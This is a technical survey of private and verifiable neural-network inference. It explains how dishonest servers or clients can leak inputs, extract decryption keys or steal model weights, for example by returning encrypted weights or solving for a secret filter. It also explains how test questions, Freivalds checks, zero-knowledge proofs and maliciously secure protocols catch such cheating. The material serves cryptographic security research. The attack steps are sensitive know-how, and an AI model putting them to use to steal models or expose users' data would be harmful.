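A client that does not share its scores may still reveal them through what it does next. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that lets Alice find out which of her contacts use a messaging app. She sends her encrypted address book, and a dishonest server returns the whole list as its answer. Alice concludes that her friend Bob uses the app, so she contacts him through it, which gives the server Bob's phone number.

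A server could similarly change a classifier so that one score rises by 1,000 whenever a scan shows a particular feature. If the client takes a score of 1,002 for a fault and asks for another run, the server learns that the feature was there. This works only if the network can recognise the feature and the server can see the client's reaction.

The server can also try to learn the client's decryption key. In a simplified form, homomorphic decryption computes c₀ + c₁·k, where c₀ and c₁ are the two parts of the ciphertext and k is the secret key. If the server sends 0 and 1 as c₀ and c₁, the client decrypts its own key. The server would have to see the decrypted result to benefit, and the client could easily recognise this ciphertext. But Viand and colleagues describe subtler attacks in which the server sends ciphertexts that fail to decrypt correctly for certain keys. The server then only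 needs to notice a failure, for instance because the client asks for a re-run or breaks off contact. Researchers have developed practical attacks of this kind against all the major schemes.

A stolen key exposes much more than one feature. In Delphi, the server could use it to decrypt E(r), then add r to the x − r it already holds to recover the input x. Using a new key for every session would limit the damage but would require generating and sending keys each time.

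### Engineered weights in PrivDNN

In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the client does most of the computing. The model's owner encrypts a few units in the early layers, called core neurons, and gives the client the rest of the network in plaintext. The client runs its image through both parts, then sends the encrypted units' outputs to the owner, who decrypts them and sends them back. The client then computes the remaining layers.

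The owner therefore sees some hidden values, and a dishonest owner could choose weights that make those values reveal the client's input. For example, a convolution filter with a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere copies the picture. Ren and colleagues argue that an attack using weights made of ones and zeros would fail because the client multiplies the values by a random number before sending them, and because the model's accuracy would drop so sharply that the client would easily notice.

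Neither reason is convincing. The client multiplies every pixel in a channel by the same random number. If three pixels are 10, 20 and 80 and the number is 7, the owner sees 70, 140 and 560, which is the same picture at a different brightness. Ren and colleagues tried two methods of reconstructing images from the multiplied values, and both failed, but their tests were for an owner who follows the protocol.

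A loss of accuracy might not expose a dishonest owner, because the owner decides which units to encrypt. An honest owner picks units the network needs, but the paper's measurements include some that hardly affect accuracy. In one digit classifier, removing an encrypted unit from each of the first two layers lowered accuracy only from 99.24% to 99.16%. A dishonest owner could turn such a pair into copying filters and train the rest of the network around them, though pooling between the layers might blur the copy. The client would also need its own labelled images to measure accuracy.

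The client benefits here because the owner sends the model only once and so can't switch to engineered weights for a particular image.

### Returning the weights instead of the answer

Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, study a company that owns a model but rents another firm's server to run it. The client and the owner each have their own key, and the server computes on the encrypted input and the encrypted weights. To decrypt the result, both must provide a partial decryption. The owner sends its part to the client, who combines the two and reads the answer. The owner never sees the answer, which is the client's private data.

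A server that colludes with the client can return the encrypted weights in place of the encrypted answer. The owner contributes its partial decryption as usual, and the client reads the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack, and the owner can't distinguish it from an honest run. A ciphertext with 1,024 slots can carry 1,024 weights, so extracting their example model of 32,768 parameters would take 32 queries, compared with about 3,300 for share shifting with ten scores.

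One defence reserves m of the slots for checks. The owner fills these with random numbers y, picks a random function g of the same form as the model, and shuffles the slots so that neither the server nor the client knows which ones hold g(y). After the server has finished, the owner multiplies every slot by a random number and helps the client decrypt the masked results. The client rounds the masked check values and returns a hash of them. If the hash matches the one the owner expects, the owner reveals the multipliers, and the client can recover its answer.

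To steal weights, the server now has to guess which slots are safe to overwrite. If d slots hold the answer, the chance of stealing k weights undetected is at most

(d / (d + m))ᵏ,

apart from the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. With 1,022 answer slots and two check slots, a server that takes one weight per query has a chance of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ of getting all 32,768. Smaller thefts are much easier, and it would have a 53% chance of getting away with 1% of the weights. With 32 check slots, the chance of stealing 128 weights in one ciphertext is 1.3%. (The paper's table has 1.1%, apparently because the calculation counts one check slot too many.)

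The bound assumes that the owner notices any change to a check slot, but the client rounds those values before hashing them, to remove the small errors of approximate encryption. A server could therefore add a tiny multiple of a weight to every slot. Suppose the weight is 3 and the server adds 0.0001 times that, or 0.0003. A check value of 0.5274 becomes 0.5277, and both round to 0.53. The client submits the same input twice, the server makes the addition only once, and the client subtracts the results to get 0.0003. This works only if the encryption errors are smaller than the addition or the client can average them out. The security proof doesn't consider this attack, and nobody seems to have tried it.

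The hash may also protect the client less well than Sperling and Kulkarni suppose. A dishonest owner could label a slot that holds part of the answer as a check slot. If the rounded value has only a few hundred possibilities, the owner can hash each one and see which matches.

The paper acknowledges other limits. The shuffled slots don't work with functions that need rotations, including some standard methods of matrix multiplication. The shuffling also makes the encrypted computation deeper. When a check fails, the owner can't tell whether the server or the client cheated, so a dishonest client could get an honest server blacklisted.

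### The same theft by a PrivDNN client

In PrivDNN, the client can steal the model without an accomplice, because it does the computing and the owner decrypts for it. It can send the owner the encrypted weights of the encrypted units instead of their outputs, and the owner decrypts the weights and sends them back. The client first multiplies the weights by a random number, as it would the outputs in an honest run, so the owner is unlikely to recognise them. Since the client already has the rest of the network in plaintext, these weights complete the model.

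Ren and colleagues respond by adding a small convolution with a 5-by-5 filter that only the owner knows. The owner applies it to the decrypted values before returning them, so the client gets mixtures of weights instead of the weights themselves. The owner can replace the filter by retraining it, and the extra layer lowers accuracy by at most 0.1%. Ren and colleagues argue that a client can't work out the filter.

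But a convolution is linear, and the client can encrypt numbers of its own. To see the problem in one dimension, suppose the secret filter is (1, 4, 2) and the client wants to learn a weight that happens to be −3. It sends the encrypted list

0, 1, 0, 0, −3, 0,

in which it supplied everything except the −3. The owner returns

1, 4, 2, −3, −12, −6.

The first three numbers are the filter, and the last three are the filter times the weight. Dividing −12 by 4 gives the weight, −3. A new filter for every request wouldn't help, because the client learns the filter and the weight from the same reply. The owner would have to check that the values came from the agreed computation. Ren and colleagues designed PrivDNN for semi-honest parties, and they say that more complex attacks need further research.

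### What a client could notice by itself

A client with a few labelled examples would soon notice random answers. Studies of ordinary language-model services show that slightly worse answers are harder to spot. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), audits that rely only on outputs or style often have limited robustness to realistic model substitution. Honest services also run the same model differently, so a client that is too suspicious will accuse honest ones.

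*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries an audit needs:

ln(1/δ) / (ε·q),

where ε is the fraction of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that a substituted answer gives itself away, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. If the server cheats on 10% of requests and a fifth of those answers look wrong, a client needs about 150 queries to have a 95% chance of catching it. If the server cheats on 1%, the client needs about 1,500. For a version of the promised model with 4-bit weights, q depends on both the model and the test prompt.

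*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test queries and send them to the real model. Private inference makes test queries more useful as a defence, because a server that can't read them can't single them out. But the client still can't tell from its own answers whether other customers get better ones.

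A client is much less likely to notice that its data are leaking. The smile classifier that revealed people's sex was as accurate as a normal one. Malekzadeh and colleagues found that such classifiers tend to give less confident outputs, but a server can remove most of that difference through training. If the leak depends on the client's reaction, a client that complains reveals the secret, just as it does when it complains about a corrupted label.

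Model theft harms the model's owner, and in both SONNI and PrivDNN the client receives the weights. The owner has to detect the theft, but in SONNI's original setting the owner sees only encrypted results.

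## Checking the server's answer

A client can catch a false answer by mixing in test questions whose answers it already knows, by checking the server's multiplications, or by asking for a proof that the server ran the promised model. Test questions work with almost any private inference protocol. Checked multiplications and proofs give stronger guarantees, but current systems that use them give up the secrecy of either the weights or the input.

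### Test questions

Fusion, a protocol by Dong and colleagues, relies on test questions that the server can't single out because it can't read them. The client makes several copies of each real input, adds public samples with known labels as tests, and shuffles everything. It then runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol on each item separately, with new masks each time, so that two copies of the same input look unrelated to the server. The client accepts the answers if enough of the public samples came back right and all copies of each real input got the same answer.

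Suppose the client has two scans, makes two copies of each, and adds two public samples. To falsify the answer for one scan without being caught, the server has to falsify both copies of that scan and leave the other four runs unchanged. There are 15 ways to pick two runs out of six, and only two of them match both copies of one scan. A server that picks two runs at random therefore avoids detection with a probability of 2/15, or about 13%.

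In general, let R be the number of real inputs, B the number of copies of each, and T the number of public samples. A server that wants to falsify i inputs has to hit exactly the right iB runs out of RB + T. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, its chance is

C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB).

Suppose the client runs B copies of each of its R inputs, along with T public samples. As long as T is at least B, the server's chance of cheating undetected is at most R / C(RB + T, B), which is its chance of falsifying a single input without being caught. With 512 inputs, five copies of each and 100 public samples, the client makes 2,660 runs and the server escapes detection about one time in two trillion.

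The formula assumes that the server must get every public sample right, but the client has to allow some mistakes because even a good model makes them. If the client accepts 95 right answers out of 100 and the model would have got them all right, the server can falsify five and still pass. With a batch of eight inputs and eight copies of each, a server that falsifies 13 random runs escapes detection if eight of them are the copies of one input and the other five are public samples. This happens about one time in ten billion, which is 134 times as often as the formula allows. In the batch of 512, this allowance doesn't help the server.

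Each input takes less work as the batch grows, because a larger batch needs fewer copies and shares the 100 public samples among more inputs. The table shows measurements for ResNet50, an image classifier, with Cheetah as the underlying protocol. The internet connection had a delay of 40 milliseconds.

| Real inputs | Copies of each | Runs per input | Traffic per input | Time per input, internet | Time per input, local network |
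|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 39.9 GiB | 34.2 min | 20.4 min |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 19.7 GiB | 16.9 min | 10.1 min |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.2 GiB | 11.3 min | 6.8 min |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 10.1 GiB | 8.7 min | 5.2 min |
| CrypTFlow2, unchecked | 1 | 1 | 26.7 GiB | 10.2 min | 4.0 min |

In the largest of these batches, Fusion is 1.18 times faster than semi-honest CrypTFlow2 over the internet. On a local network it is 1.3 times slower, although the paper's introduction says 1.3 times faster. The comparison mostly shows that Cheetah is more efficient than CrypTFlow2. A client that trusted the server could run Cheetah once per input, so the third column gives the overhead of checking. The client also can't trust any answer until the whole batch is finished, which would take about three days for 512 images over the internet.

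Fusion has a much larger advantage over LevioSA, a general maliciously secure protocol. On 1,845 speech samples and a four-layer network, Fusion took 0.72 minutes and sent 0.67 GiB, while LevioSA took 34.6 minutes and sent 20.7 GiB.

The public samples also provide a rough test of the model's quality. A model that is right 90% of the time will get at least 95 out of 100 samples right in about 6% of batches. The copies don't expose a server that uses the same bad model throughout, because its answers are consistent. A model that is accurate on ordinary samples and wrong only for some rare kind of patient will pass both checks.

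### Freivalds' test

Most of a network's computation is multiplying a table of weights M by a list of numbers x. Suppose the server returns a list y as the value of M·x. In Freivalds' test, the client draws a random list r and compares r·y with (r·M)·x. If y is right, the two are equal, because r·(M·x) = (r·M)·x.

Take M = [[2, 3], [5, 1]] and x = (4, 5), and calculate modulo 101. The right answer is (23, 25). With r = (7, 10), the client gets r·M = (64, 31), and

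(r·M)·x = 64·4 + 31·5 = 411 = 7.

For the right answer, r·y is 7·23 + 10·25 = 411, which also reduces to 7. If the server returns (23, 26) instead, r·y is 421, which reduces to 17, so the client rejects the answer.

A wrong answer passes only if r times the error is zero modulo p, which is true for one in p of the possible lists r. The chance is about 1% when p is 101 and about one in two billion when p is a 31-bit prime. It doesn't depend on which error the server chooses or how much computing power it has.

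Calculating r·M takes as many multiplications as calculating M·x, so a client that needs only one product could calculate it itself with no extra work. The test saves work if the client calculates r·M once and uses it for many inputs. For a table with 16,384 rows and columns, a full product takes 268 million multiplications, but once r·M is known, each check takes only 32,768.

The check works only if r stays secret. If the server knew that r was (7, 10), it could add (10, −7) to the right answer and return (33, 18), which would also pass because 7·33 + 10·18 = 411.

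### Cheaper checks in Maverick

In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) reduce the work needed for each new challenge by filling r mostly with zeros, so the client needs only a few rows of the table to calculate r·M.

On its own, this would be a poor test. If the server changes one number out of 16,384 and r has 31 non-zero entries, the client misses the change 99.8% of the time. So the client first encodes the answer with an error-correcting code, which spreads every error over many positions. One could, for example, replace two numbers a and b with the four numbers

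a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b.

If the server's answer is off by (0, 1), the encoded answer is off by (1, 2, 3, 4). Any error in the answer changes at least three of the four encoded values, so a client that checks one at random catches it at least three quarters of the time.

The code in Maverick's basic benchmark makes the list eight times as long and spreads every error over at least half of it. A challenge with 31 non-zero entries then misses the error about one time in two billion, and the client tests each answer with two challenges. The table of weights has to be encoded too, but the encoding doesn't depend on the client's input, so anyone can do it once in advance and anyone else can check the result.

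### Who holds the weights in Maverick

In Maverick, unlike in Delphi, the server computes only the linear layers, and the client computes attention, normalisation and the activation functions. The client therefore sees the input and output of every linear layer, which would soon reveal the weights of a secret model. This doesn't matter because Maverick is meant for models whose weights are public, such as Qwen and Llama 4. The client uses the server because the model is too big for its own machine.

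An extension of Maverick lets the client hide a table it owns, but requires the preprocessing to be done privately. Neither version hides the server's weights from the client, so Maverick provides only one of the two protections expected of private inference.

To hide its input, the client adds a mask x′ to x and later subtracts M·x′ from the server's answer. In the example above, with x′ = (60, 70), the client sends (64, 75) and the server returns (50, 92). The client subtracts M·x′, which is (27, 67), and gets (23, 25).

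If the mask were completely random, the client would have to calculate M·x′ in full, which is the work it wanted to avoid. So it builds the mask by adding up about 155 columns of a public table, each multiplied by a random number. The products of M with those columns can be prepared in advance, and the client then only combines them in the same way. Unlike a one-time pad, this mask hides the input only under dual-LPN, the standard assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish such sums from random numbers. The client runs the check on the masked numbers, so the same test works with or without privacy.

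### How fast Maverick is

In the mode without privacy, the server sees the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the result of every multiplication to the client, which repeats the other steps and checks each product. With Qwen3-32B, a laptop produced about 8 tokens per second and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte graphics card about 18. That is 81 to 270 times faster than running the model locally, partly because the model doesn't fit in either machine's memory, so a local run has to read it from disk for every token. With the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, the laptop produced 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33.

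The check takes the laptop 8.5 milliseconds per token. The main overhead is network traffic, about 13.8 megabytes per token for Qwen3-32B. Both machines also have to get identical results from their floating-point arithmetic, or an honest server's answers would fail the check. Merbaum and colleagues therefore built all the non-linear functions from the few operations that every standard processor rounds the same way.

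With privacy, Maverick produced 18 to 22 tokens per second on Qwen2.5-72B. MOSAIC, a system that hides the input and the model from the server but doesn't check the answers, produced fewer than two. MOSAIC's figure includes the time spent preparing masks, but Maverick's doesn't.

In this test, though, the "client" was a high-end data-centre GPU, connected directly to the server's GPU in the same machine. Qwen3-32B needs 257 of these multiplications per token, and each needs a reply before the next can start. Over the 10-millisecond internet connection from the laptop test, the waiting alone would take 2.6 seconds per token. The private mode therefore suits a trusted processor that hands work to untrusted ones nearby, but it isn't yet much use to a patient at home.

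### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A server can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the promised model without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

The commitment is a short string, such as the root of a tree of hashes, that fixes all the weights without revealing them. The server publishes it once. For each request, a typical system works as follows.

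The server runs a whole-number version of the model, records every hidden value, and commits to this record as well. The computation is now a long list of equations. Each linear layer's output must equal its weights times its input, and each activation must match an entry in a fixed table. The server shows that random combinations of these equations hold. Much as in Freivalds' test, a false record would almost certainly break a random combination. The random numbers come from a hash of the commitments, so the server can't choose them first and then make up a record to fit. Random masks conceal the few hidden values that the check would otherwise expose.

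The client learns that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces this output from this input. It learns nothing else about the weights. Anyone else with the input, the output and the proof can also check the proof.

A proof system that leaves out the masks could give the client a new way to extract the model. *Sable* (2026) describes such a system for language models, in which each proof reveals a little about the hidden values. The paper estimates that these proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 requests, and it recommends the system for auditing open models.

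The server normally sees the client's input. Dong and colleagues object that zkCNN and Mystique, two early systems from 2021, protect the model or the input, but not both. Later work has mostly kept the same arrangement and moved on to bigger models. For instance, *zkGPT*, a 2025 system by Qu, Sun and colleagues, has the provider prove that it ran the language model correctly, without revealing the parameters, so it can't secretly substitute a smaller model.

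### How long a proof takes

In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reported that existing proof systems still took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and has not yet finished proving that this version hides the weights.

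Anthropic's system, FlashProve, is far ahead of these. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, for the same 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 that ran in the Yale tests. (Meta calls this version Maverick too, but it has nothing to do with the Yale protocol.)

| System | Model | Prover time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint quoted by noze | Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token, one processor core |
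| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s of GPU time |
| FlashProve, one new token after a 1,024-token prompt | Llama 4, 400B | 58.8 s, one H100 |
| FlashProve, headline speed | Llama 4, 400B | 110 tokens per second, one H100 |

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, a prompt of 1,024 tokens should take about nine seconds, but Merbaum and colleagues quote 58.8 seconds. The gap probably arises because much of the work is the same for every proof, and the faster figure comes from a longer text that spreads this work over more tokens. A user who wants a proof for one short answer should expect it to take closer to 58.8 seconds, plus about 21 seconds to verify.

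Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A provider would be unlikely to accept that for every request, but it could prove a random sample if it had to commit to its answers before learning which ones the client would pick. According to *Sable*, each proof is about 18.8 megabytes, and Sable's own proofs are 6 to 27 times larger.

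These times are all for inputs that are not private. If the input is encrypted, the server has to prove that it carried out the encrypted computation correctly, and computing under homomorphic encryption takes much more arithmetic than running the original model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that private inference can itself allow verification with little computation. Its protocols work with different privacy methods, though each method allows different attacks.

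### What a successful check establishes

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced this output from this input. As with malicious security, it doesn't show that the model is good, because the server can commit to any weights.

A commitment is more useful if someone has tested the committed model. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions the possibility of showing that the model in use is the one evaluators examined. An evaluator could publish its results next to the commitment, and clients could insist on proofs for that commitment. A public commitment would also stop the server from secretly giving some clients a worse model, as long as clients compare the commitments they receive.

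Language model providers often put a hidden prompt in front of the user's, and the proof has to cover it too. Otherwise, the provider could run the right model with the wrong instructions. Song lists hidden prompts among the things that clients currently can't verify. Random sampling leaves another gap, because a provider that picks the random numbers can run the model repeatedly until it gets an answer it likes, and then prove that one. Maverick avoids this by always taking the most likely token or by using a random seed that both parties agree on in advance.

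Verification also doesn't show that the server learned nothing. In FlashProve's setting, the server reads the prompt. Even when the input is hidden, a model can encode a second attribute in its scores, as the smile classifier described earlier does. Such a model passes the check because it is the model the server committed to.

FlashProve proves its protocol secure in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but it only tests the C++ and CUDA programs that carry out the protocol.

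### Whether a rejection leaks

The client's reaction to a failed check can reveal information to the server, as it can with a corrupted wire label. The amount revealed depends on what data the check uses.

With the zero-knowledge proofs above, the client checks only things that the server already has, so the server could predict a rejection and learns nothing from it. In Maverick's private mode, the client uses a secret challenge to check masked numbers that the server also has, so a rejection can reveal something about the challenge but not about the input. In the small example, an error of (1, k) passes for only one value of k modulo 101, so each rejection rules out one possibility. After at most 100 rejections, the server would know how to pass every time. With realistic numbers this would take billions of attempts, and the client can replace its challenge as soon as it catches the server.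 For Qwen3-32B, the replacement takes about 1.5 seconds, but the client needs 256 gigabytes of disk space for the encoded weights.

Fusion is more exposed, because the client compares real answers. If the underlying protocol is Delphi, the server could garble one run's circuit so that the answer is wrong only when a particular hidden value is negative. In the batch of 512 inputs, 96% of the runs are copies of real inputs, so a wrong answer would probably disagree with the answers from four other copies of the same input. If the client rejected, the server would learn that the value was negative, though not which of the 512 inputs it belonged to. The security proof doesn't appear to rule this out, because it simulates the server's view using the semi-honest protocol's simulator, which assumes that the server follows the protocol.

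The client makes Fusion's comparison on its own machine after the last message, so it doesn't have to tell the server that the check failed. The server can still guess this if the client complains or sends the same scans again.

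## Protection against either party

Muse and SIMC stop a dishonest client, and Fusion's test questions catch a server that returns false answers. Combining them would still leave the client's input exposed, because a server can break the protocol, read the input and then return the right answer.

*Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* points out that the party garbling a circuit can garble a different one without the other party being able to tell. In Delphi, the server can get the same effect with false labels. The client gets the labels for r′, the mask that hides the ReLU's result, by oblivious transfer. If the server offers the same label for both values of a bit, the client receives that label whichever value it asks for. The circuit then subtracts a number that the server chose, not r′.

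In the running example, the input is 7, the weight is 3 and the ReLU's true output is 21. Suppose the server makes the circuit subtract 50. The server then receives 21 − 50 = −29, or 72 modulo 101, adds 50 to get 21, and divides by 3 to get the client's input. In a real network, the server could use first-layer weights that copy the picture.

This makes the next layer's result wrong, because the client still uses r′ as its share. But the server now knows the input and can run its real model on it without encryption. In the last ReLU layer, it sets the labels for the client's share of y so that the share counts as zero, and supplies the correct hidden values as its own share. The final scores are then correct, so the server passes every test question. The attack follows from Delphi's steps but has not been tested experimentally. It should also work against Muse, since Muse doesn't check the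 labels that the server offers.

Full malicious security must therefore hold both parties to the protocol at every step. Two general-purpose methods do this without outside help, one using authentication tags and the other using garbled circuits.

### Tags with a split key

SPDZ, a general protocol from 2012, and its faster successor Overdrive use the same kind of tags as Muse but split the key into additive shares, so neither party knows the key.

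Suppose the parties calculate modulo 101. The client's share of the key is 30 and the server's is 78, which makes the key 7. The hidden number is 21, with shares 4 and 17. Its tag is 7·21 = 147, with shares 60 and 87. To reveal the number, the parties announce 4 and 17 and add them. Each party then multiplies its share of the key by 21 and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The client gets 36 and the server gets 65, which add up to 0 modulo 101.

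If the server announces 18 instead of 17, the two results add up to −7. To hide the false value, the server would have to add the key, 7, to its result, but it doesn't know the key. Both parties commit to their results before revealing them, because otherwise the second to reveal could choose a number that made the sum zero.

This adds fairly little overhead to the online phase. The parties compute on tags as well as numbers, and they can check many tags at once by checking a random combination of them. Most of the overhead is in preprocessing, where the parties make the multiplication triples. Both parties contribute encrypted random numbers, and each must prove in zero knowledge that its ciphertexts are valid. These proofs are the largest source of overhead in SPDZ.

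A party can also spoil a triple, so that z is not u·v. LowGear, one of Overdrive's two versions, catches this by sacrificing a second triple (u′, v, z′) with the same v. The parties draw a random t, reveal t·u − u′, and check that

t·z − z′ − (t·u − u′)·v = 0.

If z is wrong by e and z′ by e′, the left side equals t·e − e′, which is zero for at most one value of t. The parties then discard the second triple. Rivinius modified LowGear to remove this step, which saves bandwidth and rounds of messages.

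Neural networks need many triples because a protocol that protects against a malicious server must treat the weights as tagged hidden numbers. In the basic version, every product of a weight and a hidden value uses up one triple, so a single ResNet-18 prediction needs about 1.8 billion. Matrix triples, which cover a whole matrix product at once, reduce the work. Muse avoids these triples in its linear layers by assuming that the server follows the protocol, which probably explains much of its advantage over Overdrive in preprocessing.

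### Authenticated garbling

The other method keeps the garbled circuit but stops the garbler from building it alone. Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017), in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, start from a form of garbling in which the evaluator sees every bit XORed with a random mask bit. Normally the garbler knows the masks, so it can corrupt a gate and learn the real bits if the evaluator aborts.

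In authenticated garbling, each party holds one share of every mask bit, so neither knows the bit itself. Suppose a server corrupts the ciphertexts for a masked bit of 0. The client encounters them when the mask bit equals the real bit. This happens half the time whether the real bit is 0 or 1, so an abort reveals nothing about the real bit.

The gate's ciphertexts depend on the masks, so the parties hold the ciphertexts as shares too. The server sends its shares to the client, which combines them with its own. The server could still flip its share of a masked bit, so each such share carries a tag that the client checks with its own key.

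One common benchmark is a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. The 2017 protocol took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.1 for semi-honest garbling. Both times exclude about 20 milliseconds for the first oblivious transfers. The 16.6 milliseconds included 10.9 for preparation that doesn't depend on the circuit, 4.8 for building the circuit, and 0.9 for the online phase. For the hash function SHA-256, the protocol took 157 milliseconds, compared with 9.6 for semi-honest garbling.

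The extra traffic has since become small. The protocol in *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sends about 300 bits per AND gate, 17% more than the 256 bits of the usual semi-honest method. A newer semi-honest method needs only 192 bits, but at the time nobody knew how to authenticate it.

For a neural network, though, 17% can still be a lot: it would add about 2.5 terabytes to the 14 needed to garble all of ResNet-18. Garbling only the ReLUs would take far less data, but the parties would then need another way to check the linear layers and the shares passed between those layers and the ReLUs. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues still described maliciously secure two-party inference for transformers as an open challenge.

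### A helper without data

*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds a helper machine that takes over much of the preprocessing in a computation between two or more parties. The protocol allows either all but one of the parties to be malicious or the helper to be curious, but the helper must follow the protocol and must not collude with a dishonest party.

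The helper knows the random mask on every hidden value, and the parties know the masked values. If the helper gave its masks to the server, the server could subtract them and read the client's input. The paper suggests that a cloud provider could be the helper, as long as it has no input of its own. The model's owner can't be the helper because its weights are an input, so the client and the owner have to find a third organisation.

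Because the helper knows the masks, it can multiply them itself and hand out shares of the products, with no encryption or proofs. It also speeds up polynomials, which this protocol uses in place of ReLU. The helper draws a random r and gives the parties shares of r and r². The parties learn c = x − r, which the helper must not see. They can then compute

x·r = c·r + r² and x² = c·x + x·r

from their shares without sending any messages, because c is public to both of them. With x = 7 and r = 40, c is −33, x·r is −1,320 + 1,600 = 280, and x² is −231 + 280 = 49.

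The polynomial that replaces ReLU has degree four and works only between −7 and 7. A hidden value of 20 would become about −138. Wang and colleagues train the network to keep hidden values in this range, and its accuracy is within 0.5% of the ReLU version's. But the training uses ordinary pictures, and a client could submit an abnormal one that pushes hidden values out of range. With the paper's parameters, a value of about 4,600 would make the arithmetic wrap around, which might allow the wraparound attack described earlier.

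On AlexNet, an image classifier, with ImageNet pictures, the online phase took 62 seconds on a local network and 113 seconds on a simulated internet connection. MD-SONIC, a recent protocol with SPDZ-style tags and no helper, took 324 and 344 seconds. Traffic was about the same, at 70 and 68 megabytes. (Oddly, the new protocol sent more, 93 megabytes, for the smaller pictures of Tiny-ImageNet.)

Wang and colleagues argue that the speedup does not come only from their weaker assumption. Their way of evaluating polynomials is an improvement, but the experiment can't isolate its effect, because MD-SONIC computes true ReLUs and has no helper. The timings also leave out preprocessing, where the helper probably saves the most time.

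### Three servers

In Mosformer, Cheng and colleagues' protocol for transformers, the client and the model's owner each split their data among three servers, which run the inference. The protocol protects against one malicious server, but two servers that collude can read both the input and the weights.

Each hidden number is split into three parts, and each server holds two of them. If 21 is split into 10 + 5 + 6, the first server might hold 10 and 5, the second 5 and 6, and the third 6 and 10. No server can work out the number alone, but two servers hold each part, so a server that misreports a part contradicts the other server holding it.

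Like CRISP, Mosformer uses function secret sharing for non-linear functions, but it needs no outside dealer. Each server makes keys for the other two servers, which then check the keys.

The basic operation tests whether a hidden number c is zero. The third server picks a random position α and gives the other two servers shares of α, along with keys that expand into shares of a list with a 1 at position α and zeros elsewhere. The two servers reveal c + α and look up their shares of the entry at that position. If α is 3, the entry is the 1 at position 3 when c is 0, and a zero at position 5 when c is 2. To check the third server's work, the two servers confirm that the list adds up to 1 and that the 1 is at position α.

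Comparing two numbers takes one such test per bit. To check whether 3 (0011) is less than 5 (0101), the servers compute a number for each bit position. That number is zero only if the two inputs first differ at that position and the first input has the 0 there. Here the servers get 1, 0, 3, 3, and the zero shows that 3 is less than 5. For 7 and 5 they get 1, 1, 2, 2, which has no zero, so 7 is not less than 5. A server could still cheat during the comparison, so every pair of servers runs it and a tag check catches a false result.

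Mosformer outperforms semi-honest systems only in the online phase. For BERT-base with 128 input tokens on a local network, the online phase took 59 seconds with Mosformer and 185 with BumbleBee. Mosformer also needed 548 seconds and 67 gigabytes of traffic for preprocessing, which BumbleBee does not require. In total, Mosformer needed 607 seconds and 72 gigabytes, and BumbleBee 185 seconds and 6.4 gigabytes. On a slower connection, the total time was about 25 minutes for Mosformer and about 5 for BumbleBee. For GPT-2, Mosformer's traffic was higher even in the online phase, at 3.07 gigabytes compared with BumbleBee's 2.77.

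BumbleBee also involves only the client and the server, so a fairer measure of what malicious security adds is Mosformer without its checks, which took 20 seconds online and 323 seconds in preprocessing. The checks tripled the online time and made preprocessing 1.7 times as long. A service that can preprocess overnight might accept the extra time, if it can find three operators that won't collude.

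### Hardware that runs the agreed code

An older approach keeps a semi-honest protocol and uses hardware to make deviating from it physically difficult. *CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) has each party run the protocol inside a chip that certifies which program is running and signs every message. The other parties reject any message without a valid signature. A party can still choose its input, but it can't alter a share or garble an incorrect circuit.

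The chip only has to keep its signing key secret, since anyone who extracted the key could sign false messages. The chip's owner may watch everything else inside it, because the semi-honest protocol already protects the other parties' data against that.

CrypTFlow's main protocol has three parties, of which one may be malicious, so no two may collude. It ran ResNet50 on ImageNet pictures in about 30 seconds with semi-honest security and in under two minutes with the hardware checks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same method could protect Delphi and Gazelle. Every client would then need a suitable chip, which is a demanding requirement for owners of household devices such as baby monitors.

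The systems in the table rely on different assumptions, so they can't be ranked by their times. The two AlexNet rows are the closest to a direct comparison because they use the same model and test network. All times are for local networks.

| Protocol | Who may be malicious | What else must hold | Computation | Time and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated garbling (2017) | Either party | Nothing | One AES encryption | 16.6 ms in total |
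| MD-SONIC | Either party | Nothing | AlexNet, ImageNet | 324 s, 68 MB online |
| Helper-assisted protocol | Either party | Helper follows the protocol and doesn't collude | AlexNet, ImageNet | 62 s, 70 MB online |
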